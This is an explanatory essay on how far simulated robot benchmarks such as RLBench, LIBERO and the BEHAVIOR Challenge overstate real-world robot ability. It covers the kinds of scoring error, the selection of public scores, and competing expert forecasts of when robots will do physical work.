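# Do simulated benchmarks overstate what robots can do in the real world? Evidence for forecasting

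## What simulated benchmarks measure, and four ways they can mislead

A robot benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare the programs that control robots. Most benchmarks in common use are *simulated benchmarks*, which run inside a computer. A simulator, software like that used to move objects in a video game, models a robot arm, a table and the things on it. The program being tested moves the simulated arm, and another program checks whether the arm has completed the task. People forecasting when machines will do physical work also use the scores, because they need numbers and simulated benchmarks produce many of them.

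### How a robot test works

Roboticists call the program under test a *policy*. It turns the robot's sensor readings (mostly camera images and joint positions) into movements many times a second, and is now usually a neural network. Many of the best-known policies are *vision-language-action models*, which take camera images and a written instruction such as "Move the scissors right" and output movements. Their developers usually start with a network already trained on captioned images to relate words to pictures, then train it further on recordings of robots at work.

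Those recordings come largely from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot remotely. The operator may move a second arm of the same build, whose motions the robot copies, or use a VR headset. Each good run becomes a demonstration for the policy to imitate. The robot being steered can be simulated. For *SO-101 Bench*, a benchmark built around a cheap 3D-printed arm, Hickok (2026) used a simulated arm to collect 3,629 teleoperated demonstrations, 18.5 hours in all.

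The test consists of many attempts, called *episodes*. *RoboScope Kit* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes each episode as beginning from a task and a starting arrangement that the benchmark defines. The simulator draws what the cameras would see, the policy returns a movement, and the simulator advances the world by one step. This repeats until the task succeeds or the episode runs out of steps. A *reset* then puts the scene into the starting arrangement for the next episode.

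A program judges success, so success needs an exact definition. In Hickok's benchmark, to place one object next to another, the robot must leave the object's outline within two inches of its neighbour's. The object must have moved at least an inch, the arm must have let go, nothing else may have shifted by more than an inch, and the arrangement must hold for five seconds. The checking program reads these positions directly from the simulator, which the policy cannot do.

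The *success rate* is the share of attempts in which the policy completes the whole task. Some benchmarks also give partial credit. The best-known partial-credit score is the Q-score of BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of household chores. The two kinds of score can differ widely. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested ten policies on physical robots, and the best one earned 22.9 points out of 100 with partial credit and had a success rate of 12.8%. Comparing one benchmark's partial-credit score with another's success rate is therefore misleading, whether the tests are simulated or physical.

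### Why most testing happens in software

In a physical trial, a person has to put every object back, watch the robot and judge the result. To make this as quick as they could, Chen and colleagues built a station with fixed arms, cameras and lights, and a screen that overlays a picture of the correct starting arrangement on the live camera view so that an evaluator can restore it. One policy's 180 trials took 202 minutes. Wu and colleagues ran 5,000 simulated attempts in 66 minutes on four graphics processors. Before they tuned the software, the same job took 17.5 hours. The simulation ran about 85 times as many attempts per minute as the physical station, though the comparison is rough because the tasks differ.

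The number of attempts matters because a success rate from only a few is very uncertain. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) give the standard error of a success rate *S* over *n* independent attempts as √(*S*(1−*S*)/*n*). Ten successes in twenty attempts therefore mean 50%, give or take about 22 points (two standard errors). Telling a 60% policy from a 70% policy with the usual statistical safeguards takes about 356 attempts with each. That is between six and seven hours of robot time per policy at Chen and colleagues' pace, and under five minutes at Wu and colleagues'. Hickok notes that real-robot studies typically manage tens of attempts per condition.

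Simulation is also safer. In Chen and colleagues' physical trials, one policy sent such unstable commands that the robot moved erratically and needed close watching. In a simulator, the same fault only lowers the policy's score.

Simulated tests can also be repeated exactly if the simulator is deterministic and the random seeds are fixed, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out. Physical scenes drift, and *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026) describes how, after a failed reset that nobody notices, the next attempt starts from the wrong state and is recorded under the wrong label.

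### What a simulator has to reproduce

Simulation's speed is useful only if the simulated world resembles the real one in the ways that affect a robot's performance. Camera images matter most, because current policies rely mostly on vision. *Robot Policy Evaluation for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Yang, Eppner and colleagues, 2025) cites work in which changes in lighting and camera position alone cut success by 30 to 50%, so testing a policy under unrealistic simulated lighting is not equivalent to testing it in the real world.

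Simulated motors can also be unrealistically precise. In an early simulator for robots that drive through rooms, a command to advance 0.25 metres moved the robot exactly 0.25 metres. Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) had to add random error in *Sim2Real Predictivity*, because no physical robot moves that precisely.

Contact and friction are harder to simulate. The roboticist's essay *How do We Quantify Progress in Robotics?* uses stacking blocks as an example. In a laboratory, researchers can buy some blocks and put them in front of the robot, but in a simulator someone has to set the masses and friction and make the contact realistic. The bending of soft objects such as cloth is even harder to compute. Many benchmarks leave these objects out, including Hickok's, in which every object is rigid.

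Roboticists call the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and on a physical robot the *sim-to-real gap*. Blurry images and inaccurate friction values contribute to it, but policies can also learn to exploit a simulator's mistakes during training. Kadian and colleagues' simulator allowed robots to slide along walls after hitting them, whereas a physical robot stops. They found that policies had learned to use this sliding to take shortcuts through space that no robot could cross.

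### Four settings, from software to paid work

In a *closed simulation*, the policy learns from demonstrations recorded in a simulator and is tested in the same simulator. LIBERO, a widely used set of mostly tabletop tasks, works this way. No physical robot is involved in the demonstrations, the attempts or the scoring, although many vision-language-action models have trained on real recordings before they reach the benchmark. *Contact-Anchored Policies* (2026) notes that LIBERO and similar benchmarks exist to compare learning algorithms on a fixed set of data rather than to measure general competence.

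In a *proxy simulation*, researchers instead train policies on real robot data and score them in a software copy of a real test. For example, *Real-to-Sim Robot Policy Evaluation with Gaussian Splatting Simulation of Soft-Body Interactions* (2025) trained policies only on real demonstrations, scanned the scene to rebuild it in software, and ran the real and simulated trials from the same starting positions. People judged success in the real trials, while a program judged it in the simulated ones. According to *PolaRiS* (2025), proxy simulations exist because older benchmarks look and behave too unlike the real world to test policies trained on real data.

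Some work combines simulated and physical tests. Hickok trained and tested policies in software, as in a closed simulation, then ran five of them unchanged on the physical arm.

*Real trials* test the policy on a physical robot, with researchers choosing the task, arranging the objects and standing by. *Deployment* means regular use for real work, where nobody restores the starting arrangement unless that is a paid part of the job. Gao and colleagues separate the two because they call for different measurements. A trial yields a success rate, while sustained operation also requires tracking uptime, breakdowns and how many times per hour a person has to step in.

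Forecasters use simulated benchmarks despite this distance from paid work because they give dated, comparable numbers, and their scores are often the only series long enough to extrapolate. Chen and colleagues froze their simulated leaderboard on 3 July 2026 with 30 policies on the same 42 tasks, so anyone can compare later entries with those and estimate a trend. Deployments rarely allow such comparisons because each robot has its own hardware, site and helpers. The essay on progress in robotics also suggests that the big companies have too much to lose and too little to gain from competing in public. Even published laboratory results often omit the number of runs, the starting conditions and the definition of success, which is a central complaint of *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024).

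### Four ways a score can mislead

Suppose researchers try three policies on a real task and also score them in two simulators. All the numbers are invented.

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 80% | 50% |
| B | 45% | 65% | 55% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 30% |

Simulator 1 has a *level error*, meaning its score differs from the real score on the same task, here by 20 points every time. It still ranks the three policies correctly, so a company could use it to choose the best one. But a forecaster who took the 80% at face value would expect the best robot to fail one time in five, when it fails two times in five. Hickok's five policies showed a similar pattern, keeping their order on the physical arm while simulation overstated their success by 9 to 31 points. Simulation may also understate success. Chen and colleagues' expert operators completed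 76% of attempts when steering simulated robots and 100% when steering real ones, although the tasks and controls differed.

Simulator 2 has a *ranking error* because it puts B ahead of A, so a laboratory that used it to pick its next policy would pick the wrong one. However, its average score over the three policies matches the real-world average of 45%, so a forecaster interested only in the typical policy would do better with it than with Simulator 1.

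The usual statistics measure these two errors separately, so it helps to know which one a paper reports. The Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. It is 1.0 for Simulator 1, because adding 20 points to every score leaves the line straight, and 0.76 for Simulator 2. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a high correlation that simulated scores are close to real ones.

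The other common measure, the mean maximum rank violation, penalizes only mistakes in order. *SimFoundry* (2026) calculates it by finding, for each policy, the other policies that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it, taking the largest real performance gap among them, and averaging the results over all policies. Simulator 1 scores zero. Simulator 2 swaps A and B, whose real scores differ by 15 points. That gap counts once for A and once for B, and C contributes zero, so the average is 10 points.

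Kadian and colleagues proposed judging a simulator by whether methods that do better in simulation also do better on a real robot. Roboticists have good reason to care most about how methods rank, and this is the right test for deciding what to build next. But because it checks only the ranking, it is too weak for estimating when a robot will be good enough to do a job.

*Coverage error* arises when a benchmark leaves out part of the real job, and it can remain even when level and ranking are both right. For example, a policy might succeed 80% of the time at picking up and placing rigid objects, both in simulation and in reality. If the benchmark contains only these tasks, it won't show how the policy would do at clearing a kitchen, where they might make up 40% of the job. The rest is wet dishes, cloths and a drawer that sticks, and if the policy succeeds at those 10% of the time, its success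 rate over the whole job is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 10%, or 38%.

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) ranks coverage as the most fundamental limitation of current robot evaluation. In *X2Real* (2026), the robotics company X Square Robot criticizes earlier benchmarks for having only a handful of tasks, mostly pick-and-place, with a fixed set of objects. Two omissions, *transfer* and *long tasks*, matter especially for forecasts. Transfer means doing a learned task with objects or in places absent from the training data. Long tasks have many dependent steps and last minutes rather than seconds.

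The last error is to assume that policies reach a score in real conditions on the same date they reach it in simulation. The time between the two dates is the *lag*. If the best policy first reaches 80% in a simulator in January 2025, and policies first reach 80% on the same tasks in real trials in July 2026, the lag is eighteen months, and a forecaster who ignored it was eighteen months early.

On a graph of simulated and real scores over time, level error is the vertical distance between the two curves and lag is the horizontal distance. Converting one into the other depends on how fast real scores rise. A 20-point level error amounts to a lag of one year if real scores rise 20 points a year, and six months if they rise 40. If real scores have stalled, the level error can't be used to estimate when they will catch up.

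The lag also depends on what counts as real conditions. In the same invented case, if robots did not reach 80% in ordinary warehouses until January 2029, the lag would be eighteen months for the laboratory and four years for warehouses.

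## How fast scores on simulated robot tasks have risen

The best policies now succeed about 90% of the time or more on suites of short simulated tasks. On simulated household chores that take several minutes, the best success rate rose from 12% in November 2025 to 48% in October 2026. All of these scores come from closed simulations.

### Short tasks

RLBench is a suite of simulated tasks such as picking up objects, stacking them and operating simple mechanisms. In the standard comparison, a policy learns 18 tasks from 100 demonstrations of each. The best success rate rose from about 48% in 2022 to 89.4% in 2025, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That is roughly 14 points a year. As of January 2026, the leading method, EquAct, was 2.6 points ahead of the previous leader.

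Because scores cannot exceed 100%, percentage-point gains understate progress near the top. Successes per failure are a fairer measure. The best RLBench policy had about 0.9 successes per failure in 2022 and 8.4 in 2025, a ninefold rise.

Scores on two other common suites are even closer to 100%. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026) quotes success rates on LIBERO of 94.15% to 95.90% for the vision-language-action model MolmoAct2, depending on one training setting. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 tasks for two-armed robots, each run both in clean scenes and in scenes with random changes to the background, clutter, lighting, table height and wording of the instruction. π0.5, a vision-language-action model that the company Physical Intelligence introduced in April 2025 and that many teams still build on, averages 79.75%. At least seven newer systems have passed 90%,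 and the best, MotuBrain, averages 95.95%. The random changes lower π0.5's score by six points but do not lower MotuBrain's.

These RoboTwin figures come from *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), by Shanghai Jiao Tong University's AutoLab and the company Anyverse Dynamics. Their system averaged 95.05%, and they concluded that scores this high leave little room to tell systems apart. The remaining differences may not mean much, because each team follows its own test protocol.

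Scores on these suites are close to the maximum, so a forecaster who followed only them would see progress slow from here, however fast robots were improving. Scores on longer tasks still have room to rise.

### Household chores: the BEHAVIOR Challenge

BEHAVIOR-1K is a collection of 1,000 simulated household activities, chosen by surveying people about the chores they want robots to do. Since 2025 its makers have run a yearly competition, the BEHAVIOR Challenge, on part of the collection, with tasks ranging from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. A simulated robot with a mobile base, a bending torso and two arms has to find its way around a house, handle several objects and finish within a time limit. For the 2026 edition, the organizers supplied 20,000 teleoperated demonstrations, totaling 1,950 hours.

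Each task has a list of goal conditions. An attempt fully succeeds only if all of them hold at the end. The Q-score is the fraction that hold, averaged over attempts and then over tasks. In ten attempts at storing food, AutoLab's system had a Q-score of 0.84 but fully succeeded only once.

The first edition of the challenge had 50 tasks, which took human operators an average of 6.6 minutes each. Policies were trained and tested on the same 50 tasks. The winners, independent researchers Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak (2025), wrote in *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* that the challenge "requires very limited generalization". They replaced the written instructions to their network with a learned code for each task.

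The organizers score entries on particular starting arrangements of each task. They publish some of these so that teams can test themselves, and keep others hidden, or *held out*, for the final ranking. The table gives the held-out results. The 2025 figures come from BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and the 2026 figures come from *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* by He, Ye and colleagues (2026), the runners-up.

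| Edition | Team | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, 50 tasks | Robot Learning Collective (1st) | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2025, 50 tasks | Comet (2nd) | 0.251 | 11.4% |
| 2025, 50 tasks | The North Star (4th) | 0.120 | 7.6% |
| 2026, 100 tasks | The North Star (1st) | 0.683 | 48.2% |
| 2026, 100 tasks | IF1001 (2nd) | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026, 100 tasks | Cyber (3rd) | 0.596 | 39.6% |
| 2026, 100 tasks | Anyverse (4th) | 0.498 | 32.0% |
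| 2026, 100 tasks | Autolab (5th) | 0.495 | 30.9% |
| 2026, 100 tasks | XYRobot (6th) | 0.484 | 28.9% |

The rise is far too large to be chance, because the standard errors of the winners' success rates are between one and two percentage points. Those rates come from 500 held-out attempts in 2025 and 2,000 in 2026. The rise was also broad, since the sixth-placed team in 2026 fully succeeded more than twice as often as the 2025 winner.

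The 2026 leaderboard describes the winner's method as recursive self-improvement, in which a system repeatedly improves itself. The second and third teams used *world action models*, policies that learn to predict upcoming camera images along with the robot's movements. When He and colleagues switched from π0.5 to a world action model, they saw a substantial improvement.

### Why 12.4% and 48.2% are not directly comparable

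Half of the 2026 tasks were new, and they were slightly easier. On the public arrangements, He and colleagues' entry fully succeeded in 43.8% of attempts at the new tasks and 38.1% of attempts at the old ones. The new tasks therefore lifted its overall average by about three points, a small part of the rise.

Time limits, by contrast, got tighter. Robots were allowed twice the human operators' average time in 2025, but only one and a half times that average in 2026. On the 50 shared tasks, this cut the average limit from about 13 minutes to about 10. The 2026 scores would probably have been somewhat higher under the old rule, though the better entries also learned to work fast. On 60 tasks it could complete, He and colleagues' robot averaged 211 seconds at its fastest setting, compared with 313 for the human demonstrations.

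Even a task that appears in both editions may differ between them. The 2025 winners entered again in 2026, and their score for cooking bacon fell from 0.757 to zero. In seven of the ten public arrangements, the tray of bacon was on a fridge shelf about 41 centimetres lower than in any training demonstration. That probably explains part of the drop, although the policy also failed in the other three arrangements.

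#### Public and held-out scores

Public scores are a bigger reason for caution than any of these differences. AutoLab and Anyverse reported that their system, A²-MEAS, which adds a supervising model to a robot policy, fully succeeded in 45.4% of 1,000 attempts on the public arrangements. Its rate on the held-out arrangements was 32.05%.

The team attributes the drop to the competition's 24-gigabyte limit on graphics memory, which forced it to replace a supervising model of 27 billion parameters with one of 2 billion. But the team also entered its robot policy without a supervisor, and that entry scored 30.95% on the held-out arrangements. The policy had scored 40.6% on the public ones, using whichever model and settings the team had selected for each task. Unless the memory limit also changed how the policy itself ran, it doesn't explain this drop of about ten points.

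Selection is a likely cause. The public results come from "records selected from evaluation batches", and picking the highest-scoring of several configurations for each task favors lucky runs. If three configurations each have a true success rate of 40%, and a team tries each one ten times on a task and reports only the highest score, that score will average 53%.

He and colleagues measured how large this effect can get. Their fixed system had a public success rate of 40.9%. Taking the best result for each task from all their past evaluations would have given 55.2%, and taking the best result for each starting arrangement would have given 79.5%. They too had used earlier evaluations to choose a configuration for each task, but they then fixed the system and ran three new evaluations. Its held-out success rate was 41.2%, almost identical to the public one. The 2025 winner, Robot Learning Collective,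 also saw almost no difference between its public and held-out scores.

The BEHAVIOR (2026) rules forbid entrants to assemble a submission from the best of repeated runs. But the organizers had enough computing power to rerun only the top few entries on held-out arrangements, so lower-ranked entries have only public scores. A forecaster extending the series should use the held-out figures and not put 45.4% after 12.4%.

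#### One policy or many

Teams also differ in how many separately trained models they use to produce a score. The 2025 winners divided the 50 tasks among four versions of their network. In 2026 the same team trained a single network for all 100 tasks, while AutoLab and Anyverse used 25 versions for the original 50 tasks alone. He and colleagues kept one base network and added small sets of extra weights, called adapters, for 17 groups of tasks and four skills such as picking and placing.

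The next table compares these entries on the 50 tasks common to both editions, using public arrangements throughout.

| Entry | Trained versions | Q-score | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 4 | 0.261 | 11.2% |
| Same team in 2026, learned policy only | 1 | 0.371 | not reported |
| AutoLab and Anyverse, single policy | 1 | 0.452 | 25.6% |
| AutoLab and Anyverse, specialized policies | 25 | 0.576 | 37.4% |
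| He and colleagues | 1 plus adapters | 0.588 | 38.1% |
| AutoLab and Anyverse, full A²-MEAS system | not reported | 0.619 | 41.4% |

Selection may have inflated the AutoLab figures, but scores clearly rose. Full success on the same chores more than tripled in under a year, even with less time to do them. A single network accounts for roughly half of the gain, and much of the rest comes from specialization. The single-network scores are probably the better guide for forecasting general household robots, because a robot that depends on specialized versions needs a new one for each unfamiliar kind of chore.

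#### Thinking time

The time limit counts only simulated time. The simulation pauses until the policy sends its next movement, so a slow policy can spend a long time on a single decision if it stays within an overall computing budget. The 2026 rules allowed one second of computing for each simulator step, and 30 steps make up one simulated second, so a policy could run 30 times slower than real time without penalty.

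This allowed teams to use general-purpose language models, which the leading 2025 entries did not use. Larchenko and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, control the robot on 14 hard tasks. The model practised on training arrangements, kept notes and wrote short programs to move the robot. Its mean Q-score was 0.639, against 0.108 for the team's own policy. However, a typical attempt took 38 minutes, about 17 times longer than real time, and cost tens of dollars. In a system from the Chinese AI developer SenseNova, described by He and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra worked from notes prepared from the demonstrations and completed 37% of the 100 tasks, with one attempt at each. Preparing for a task and carrying it out took more than 400 minutes on average.

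Simulated scores can now jump when general AI models improve, even if nobody collects more robot data. Unlike a simulation, a real kitchen can't be paused while a model computes, so some of those gains will reach real robots only when the models become faster or cheaper to run.

#### How far to extend the trend

The official results work out to 0.14 successes per failure in 2025 and 0.93 in 2026. That is more than a sixfold rise in eleven months, much faster than RLBench's ninefold rise in three years. But two results can't show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down, and part of this rise probably won't repeat.

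The 2025 field was weak. Four of its 18 entries scored zero, and the winners believed their network was undertrained because its error was still falling at the deadline. In 2026, He and colleagues alone spent about 13,500 GPU-hours training their base network and task-group adapters. Making up for too little training produces a large gain only once. But several leading teams expect further gains from methods they had barely begun to use. He and colleagues think larger models and longer training will raise scores further, and Larchenko and colleagues got their language-model controller working only a day or two before the deadline.

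Scores on some chores have hardly risen. In AutoLab and Anyverse's public runs, the robot completed 11 of the 100 tasks every time and never completed 12 others. It earned no credit for making a pizza or cleaning a patio.

### The "12% of real household tasks"

One of these simulation scores reached a much wider audience in a misleading form. Stanford HAI wrote in the highlights of its chapter on technical performance that "Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks". The next sentence compares this with the 89.4% that robots reach on RLBench "in software-based simulations", and describes a wide gap between predictable laboratories and unpredictable homes. Anyone who reads only the highlights will conclude that robots do well in simulation and badly in real houses.

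The 12% is the 2025 BEHAVIOR winner's full success rate, 12.4%. Later in the same chapter, Stanford HAI correctly calls BEHAVIOR-1K "a simulation benchmark" and describes its homes as simulated. The benchmark's makers chose the tasks by asking people which chores they wanted done, which may be where the word "real" came from. That would make the chores realistic, but no robot attempted them in a real house.

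Both numbers come from simulators, so the difference between them is not evidence of a sim-to-real gap. That difference mainly reflects how long and complex the tasks are, since small chances of failure add up over many steps. A policy that succeeds at each step 89.4% of the time would complete 19 steps in a row only 12% of the time. The sim-to-real gap may still be large, but measuring it requires scores for the same policies on the same tasks in simulation and in the real world.

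The 12% figure is also out of date. The 2026 result is four times as high, but both come from a simulator, so they don't show that robots became four times as successful in real homes within a year.

A forecaster might mistake the 77-point gap between the two scores for the amount by which simulation overstates real-world performance. If they also assumed that real scores would rise as fast as RLBench's, at 14 points a year, they would wrongly conclude that real robots were five and a half years behind simulated ones.

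## Three views of what the scores say about real robots

Suppose that in 2028 a simulated robot fully succeeds in 80% of its attempts at the BEHAVIOR chores, up from 48% in 2026. A forecaster would have to decide how much sooner to expect robots that do chores in real homes. Some experts would barely change the date, because they think physical robots will trail simulated ones for many years. Others would expect robots to do the same chores almost as well in real houses soon afterwards. A third group would say that even an accurate score is of little use to a forecaster, because when robots take over work depends on reliability, cost and how fast organizations change.

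People can hold more than one of these views. For example, Rodney Brooks, the roboticist whose companies built the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks both that today's robots won't become dexterous soon and that industries adopt new machines slowly. Most of the people below write about robots in general rather than benchmarks, so how they would interpret a simulated score often has to be inferred from their arguments.

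### Physical robots will trail simulated ones for many years

The sceptics' case has five steps.

1. Most useful physical work consists of handling objects, which roboticists call *manipulation*.
2. Simulators can't yet model the contact between a robot's hand and an object accurately enough.
3. Robots therefore have to learn manipulation from real-world data, which is scarce.
4. Robots that learn from scarce data fail when they meet objects, places or tasks outside it.
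5. Simulated scores can therefore rise for years before physical robots show the same skill in ordinary places.

Even developers who expect fast progress accept that manipulation is unsolved. Theophile Gervet, president of the startup Genesis AI, told Understanding AI (2026), Timothy B. Lee's newsletter, that solving it "unlocks 90% plus of the value" in robotics. Robots that sprint or dance are weak evidence of progress on manipulation. Wai-keung Fung of Cardiff Metropolitan University points out in *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (The Conversation, 2026) that a T-shirt, unlike a finish line, changes shape as soon as a robot lifts one corner.

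Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, makes the best-known argument about contact and data. In *Closing the 100,000 Year “Data Gap” in Robotics* (2025), he grants that simulation works well for robots that fly, walk or do backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable for robot manipulation". Gripping an object depends on friction, which varies with microscopic details of the surfaces, and on slight bending of the materials. Both are extremely hard to measure or model, so a simulated grasp can look right but be physically wrong. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

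He argues that robot data is scarce by comparing it with the text and images that go into a large AI model, which a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view. The largest robot dataset reported when he wrote contained about one year of data, and many people and robots had needed most of a year to collect it. At that pace, matching the AI model's data would take 100,000 years.

Goldberg's warning depends on two assumptions. One is that data collection won't speed up, but it already has. Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* reports a training set of 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 31 years. Figure, a humanoid robot maker, adds about 35 minutes of recordings of human activity every second, according to 腾讯科技 (Tencent Technology) in *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”*. At that rate, it would collect about 2,100 years of recordings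 each year and pass 100,000 years in under half a century.

The other assumption is that only data with a robot's own motor commands counts. Figure's recordings show people, and Goldberg doubts that anyone will soon extract precise finger and object movements from video. So whether data stays scarce depends largely on whether robots can learn from recordings of people.

Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, argues that watching video won't be enough for robots to learn dexterity, because video leaves out touch. He describes an experiment in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After researchers numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took four times as long. He argues that machine learning succeeded with speech, images and text partly because engineers had already worked out how to record and transmit them in forms that keep what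 people need, which nobody has done for touch.

Brooks's readers raised two objections. One was that a woman born without a sense of touch manages daily life and a job. Brooks replied that her dexterity is very different from what factory work requires. The other objection is stronger. Researchers long expected that machines would need experience of the world to master language, and Brooks admits that language models mastered it without that experience. Touch might likewise turn out to be unnecessary for dexterity. But the reader who suggested this also noted that language models learned from the whole internet, and that no comparable store of recorded dexterity exists.

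People who build robots support the inference that scarce data leads to failure in new situations. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes an October MIT Technology Review article, which reported that the most advanced robots can do complex tasks they have practised but will very probably fail at anything outside their training data. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern neural networks, said in January 2026 that none of the humanoid makers knows how to give its robots enough intelligence for useful work. Jonathan Hurst of Agility Robotics rejects the idea that more data will solve the problem. His opinion deserves some extra weight because his company makes humanoids, whereas Brooks's makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investors' money.

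If the sceptics are right, scores on simulated chores will keep climbing between 2027 and 2030, but physical robots will mostly do narrow jobs such as moving bins and sorting packages, and home robots will still need remote operators for much of their work. Brooks wrote in September 2025 that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Hurst expects it to be ten years before robots do useful work in homes, and the Understanding AI article says the remaining problems will take "many years — maybe even decades".

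A humanoid that earned a profit before 2030 by handling varied objects without remote help would be strong evidence against this view. The view would also be weaker if policies scored about the same in simulation and on physical robots at jobs that depend on touch, such as fitting connectors or fastening buttons, because that would undermine most of the argument from contact.

### Good simulations match reality, and robots are catching up

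Optimists can accept much of what the sceptics say about closed simulations. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment*, written by the builders of the simulated benchmark RoboLab, says that a strong score in a closed simulation shows only that the policy "memorized the setup". It still describes simulation as the natural place for large-scale testing, provided that the simulation separates training from testing. The optimists' case below combines this view with the claims of companies that train robot policies.

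1. If a simulation closely copies a real test, and the policies have learned from real data, it gives roughly the scores that physical trials would give.
2. Physical robots' success in unfamiliar places rises predictably as developers add training data.
3. Developers can obtain far more data and computing power.
4. Real scores will therefore follow simulated ones after a short and shrinking lag.

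The claim about measurement is easier to defend than it may seem, because Goldberg's complaint is mainly about robots that *learn* in a simulator. In a proxy simulation, the policy never trains in the simulator, so it can't learn tricks that work only there, as Kadian and colleagues' wall-sliding robots did. Contact errors can still make the test inaccurate, since a simulated gripper may hold a cup that a real one would drop. But if the error helps every policy about equally, it raises their scores without changing their ranking.

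RoboLab doesn't show how closely simulated scores match real ones. NVIDIA's announcement includes no scores from physical trials of the same tasks, and the benchmark's first 120 tasks are all tabletop pick-and-place. Its builders also concede that simulated images don't yet match real ones. Scanning a real scene to make a more faithful copy can take over an hour, which limits how many homes or workplaces such copies can cover.

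The companies' argument about growth starts from *scaling laws*, smooth curves that relate a model's error to the amount of data or computing power used to train it. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, attributes much of AI's recent progress to ever larger training sets, and quotes a researcher who says models improve "steadily and predictably" with more data. A common form of the curve is *E* = *A* × *n*^(−α), where *E* is the error, *n* is the amount of data, and *A* and α are constants that developers fit to their own results. If α were 0.3 (an invented figure), doubling the data would cut the error by 19%, and halving the error would take about ten times as much data.

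Generalist AI reports that curves like this one describe its robot models well, and uses them to estimate how much more data a customer's task needs. It has announced that data no longer limits robotics, which contradicts Goldberg. But the error on its curve is the difference between the model's predicted movements and the recorded ones. A policy could predict movements more accurately on average and still drop as many glasses as before, if the drops come from rare mistakes.

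Physical trials in unfamiliar places are better evidence. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, a report on a robot model from the electronics company Xiaomi, found that models with stronger initial training, or *pretraining*, also did better on real robots in places they had never seen. Adcock (2026), Figure's chief executive, calls this ability to generalize "the holy grail for robotics". Figure tested it in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Its robots' full success rate was 9% without pretraining on human recordings and 56% with it. The homes and objects were not in the training data, but Figure had trained the robots on the same three chores elsewhere, so the trial tested them on new places much more than on new tasks.

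Figure ran these trials itself and chose the chores, but a stated success rate across 30 homes is still far more informative than the videos people usually use to judge robots. Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a video may show the only success in 100 attempts. The trials don't show whether real ability is rising faster than simulated ability, as it must for the gap to close.

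If the optimists are right, robots' success in unfamiliar homes should rise each year between 2027 and 2030 by amounts that developers can roughly predict from their data. Results from proxy simulations should also stay close to those from physical trials as the tasks get harder. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, called capable humanoids "a few-years-away problem" in March 2025, according to Scientific American. Elon Musk has said that Tesla could sell its Optimus humanoid to the public by the end of 2027.

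Huang went further in January 2026 and predicted that humanoids would reach human-level ability that year. In October, MIT Technology Review still described them as far from general-purpose. This miss is a reason to distrust dates from people who sell robots or the chips for them, but the scaling argument doesn't depend on Huang's dates.

The most direct evidence against the optimists would be if Figure or its competitors trained on several times as much data and their robots still failed about half the time in new homes. Real ability would then not be growing in the way the optimists describe. It would also count against them if results from proxy simulations matched physical trials less closely as policies took on longer and more delicate work.

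### Reliability, cost and organizations set the pace

Some people think the sim-to-real gap matters much less than either side supposes. Applied to robots, their argument runs as follows.

1. Employers adopt a robot when it makes a whole job cheaper and is safe enough. That depends on breakdowns, repairs, liability and the work around the robot, as well as on its skill.
2. People and organizations change these things slowly, however fast robots' skills improve.
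3. Benchmarks leave most of them out, because a program has to be able to score every task.
4. Better knowledge of the sim-to-real gap would therefore do little to improve a forecast of automation.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make the general argument that, although they expect AI to keep improving quickly, the speed of human and organizational change will limit its effects more than any lack of capability. They give the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless regulators and researchers redesign them. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count both as normal technologies, even though both transformed economies.

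Robots can have problems in deployment that simulated benchmarks don't reveal. According to Understanding AI, the price of the robot has historically been well under half the cost of putting it to work. Some of Agility's robots once began to fall over when they crouched, because a circuit board in the leg had flexed over time until a cable came loose. The fault appeared only after thousands of steps. A simulated benchmark such as BEHAVIOR would not reveal a fault like this, because its robots don't wear out. Safety takes time as well. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What "Safe Robot" Means*, imagine humanoids working in care homes in 2036 and warn that this will remain "a fiction without robotics safety".

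The criticism of benchmarks comes from research on office work. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls the use of benchmarks to anticipate automation "fundamentally flawed". A benchmark that is quick to run and score needs tidy tasks with clear endings, and most jobs are messier. The article's example is GDPval, a set of realistic work tasks that OpenAI built at great expense. AI models matched human experts on it soon after its release, yet in February 2026 the article still described AI's economic effects as muted. Kapoor and colleagues similarly see a "growing chasm" between AI's results on tasks that are easy to verify and its results on open-ended ones. Simulated robot tasks are about as easy to verify as tasks can be, since the scoring program has access to every object's position.

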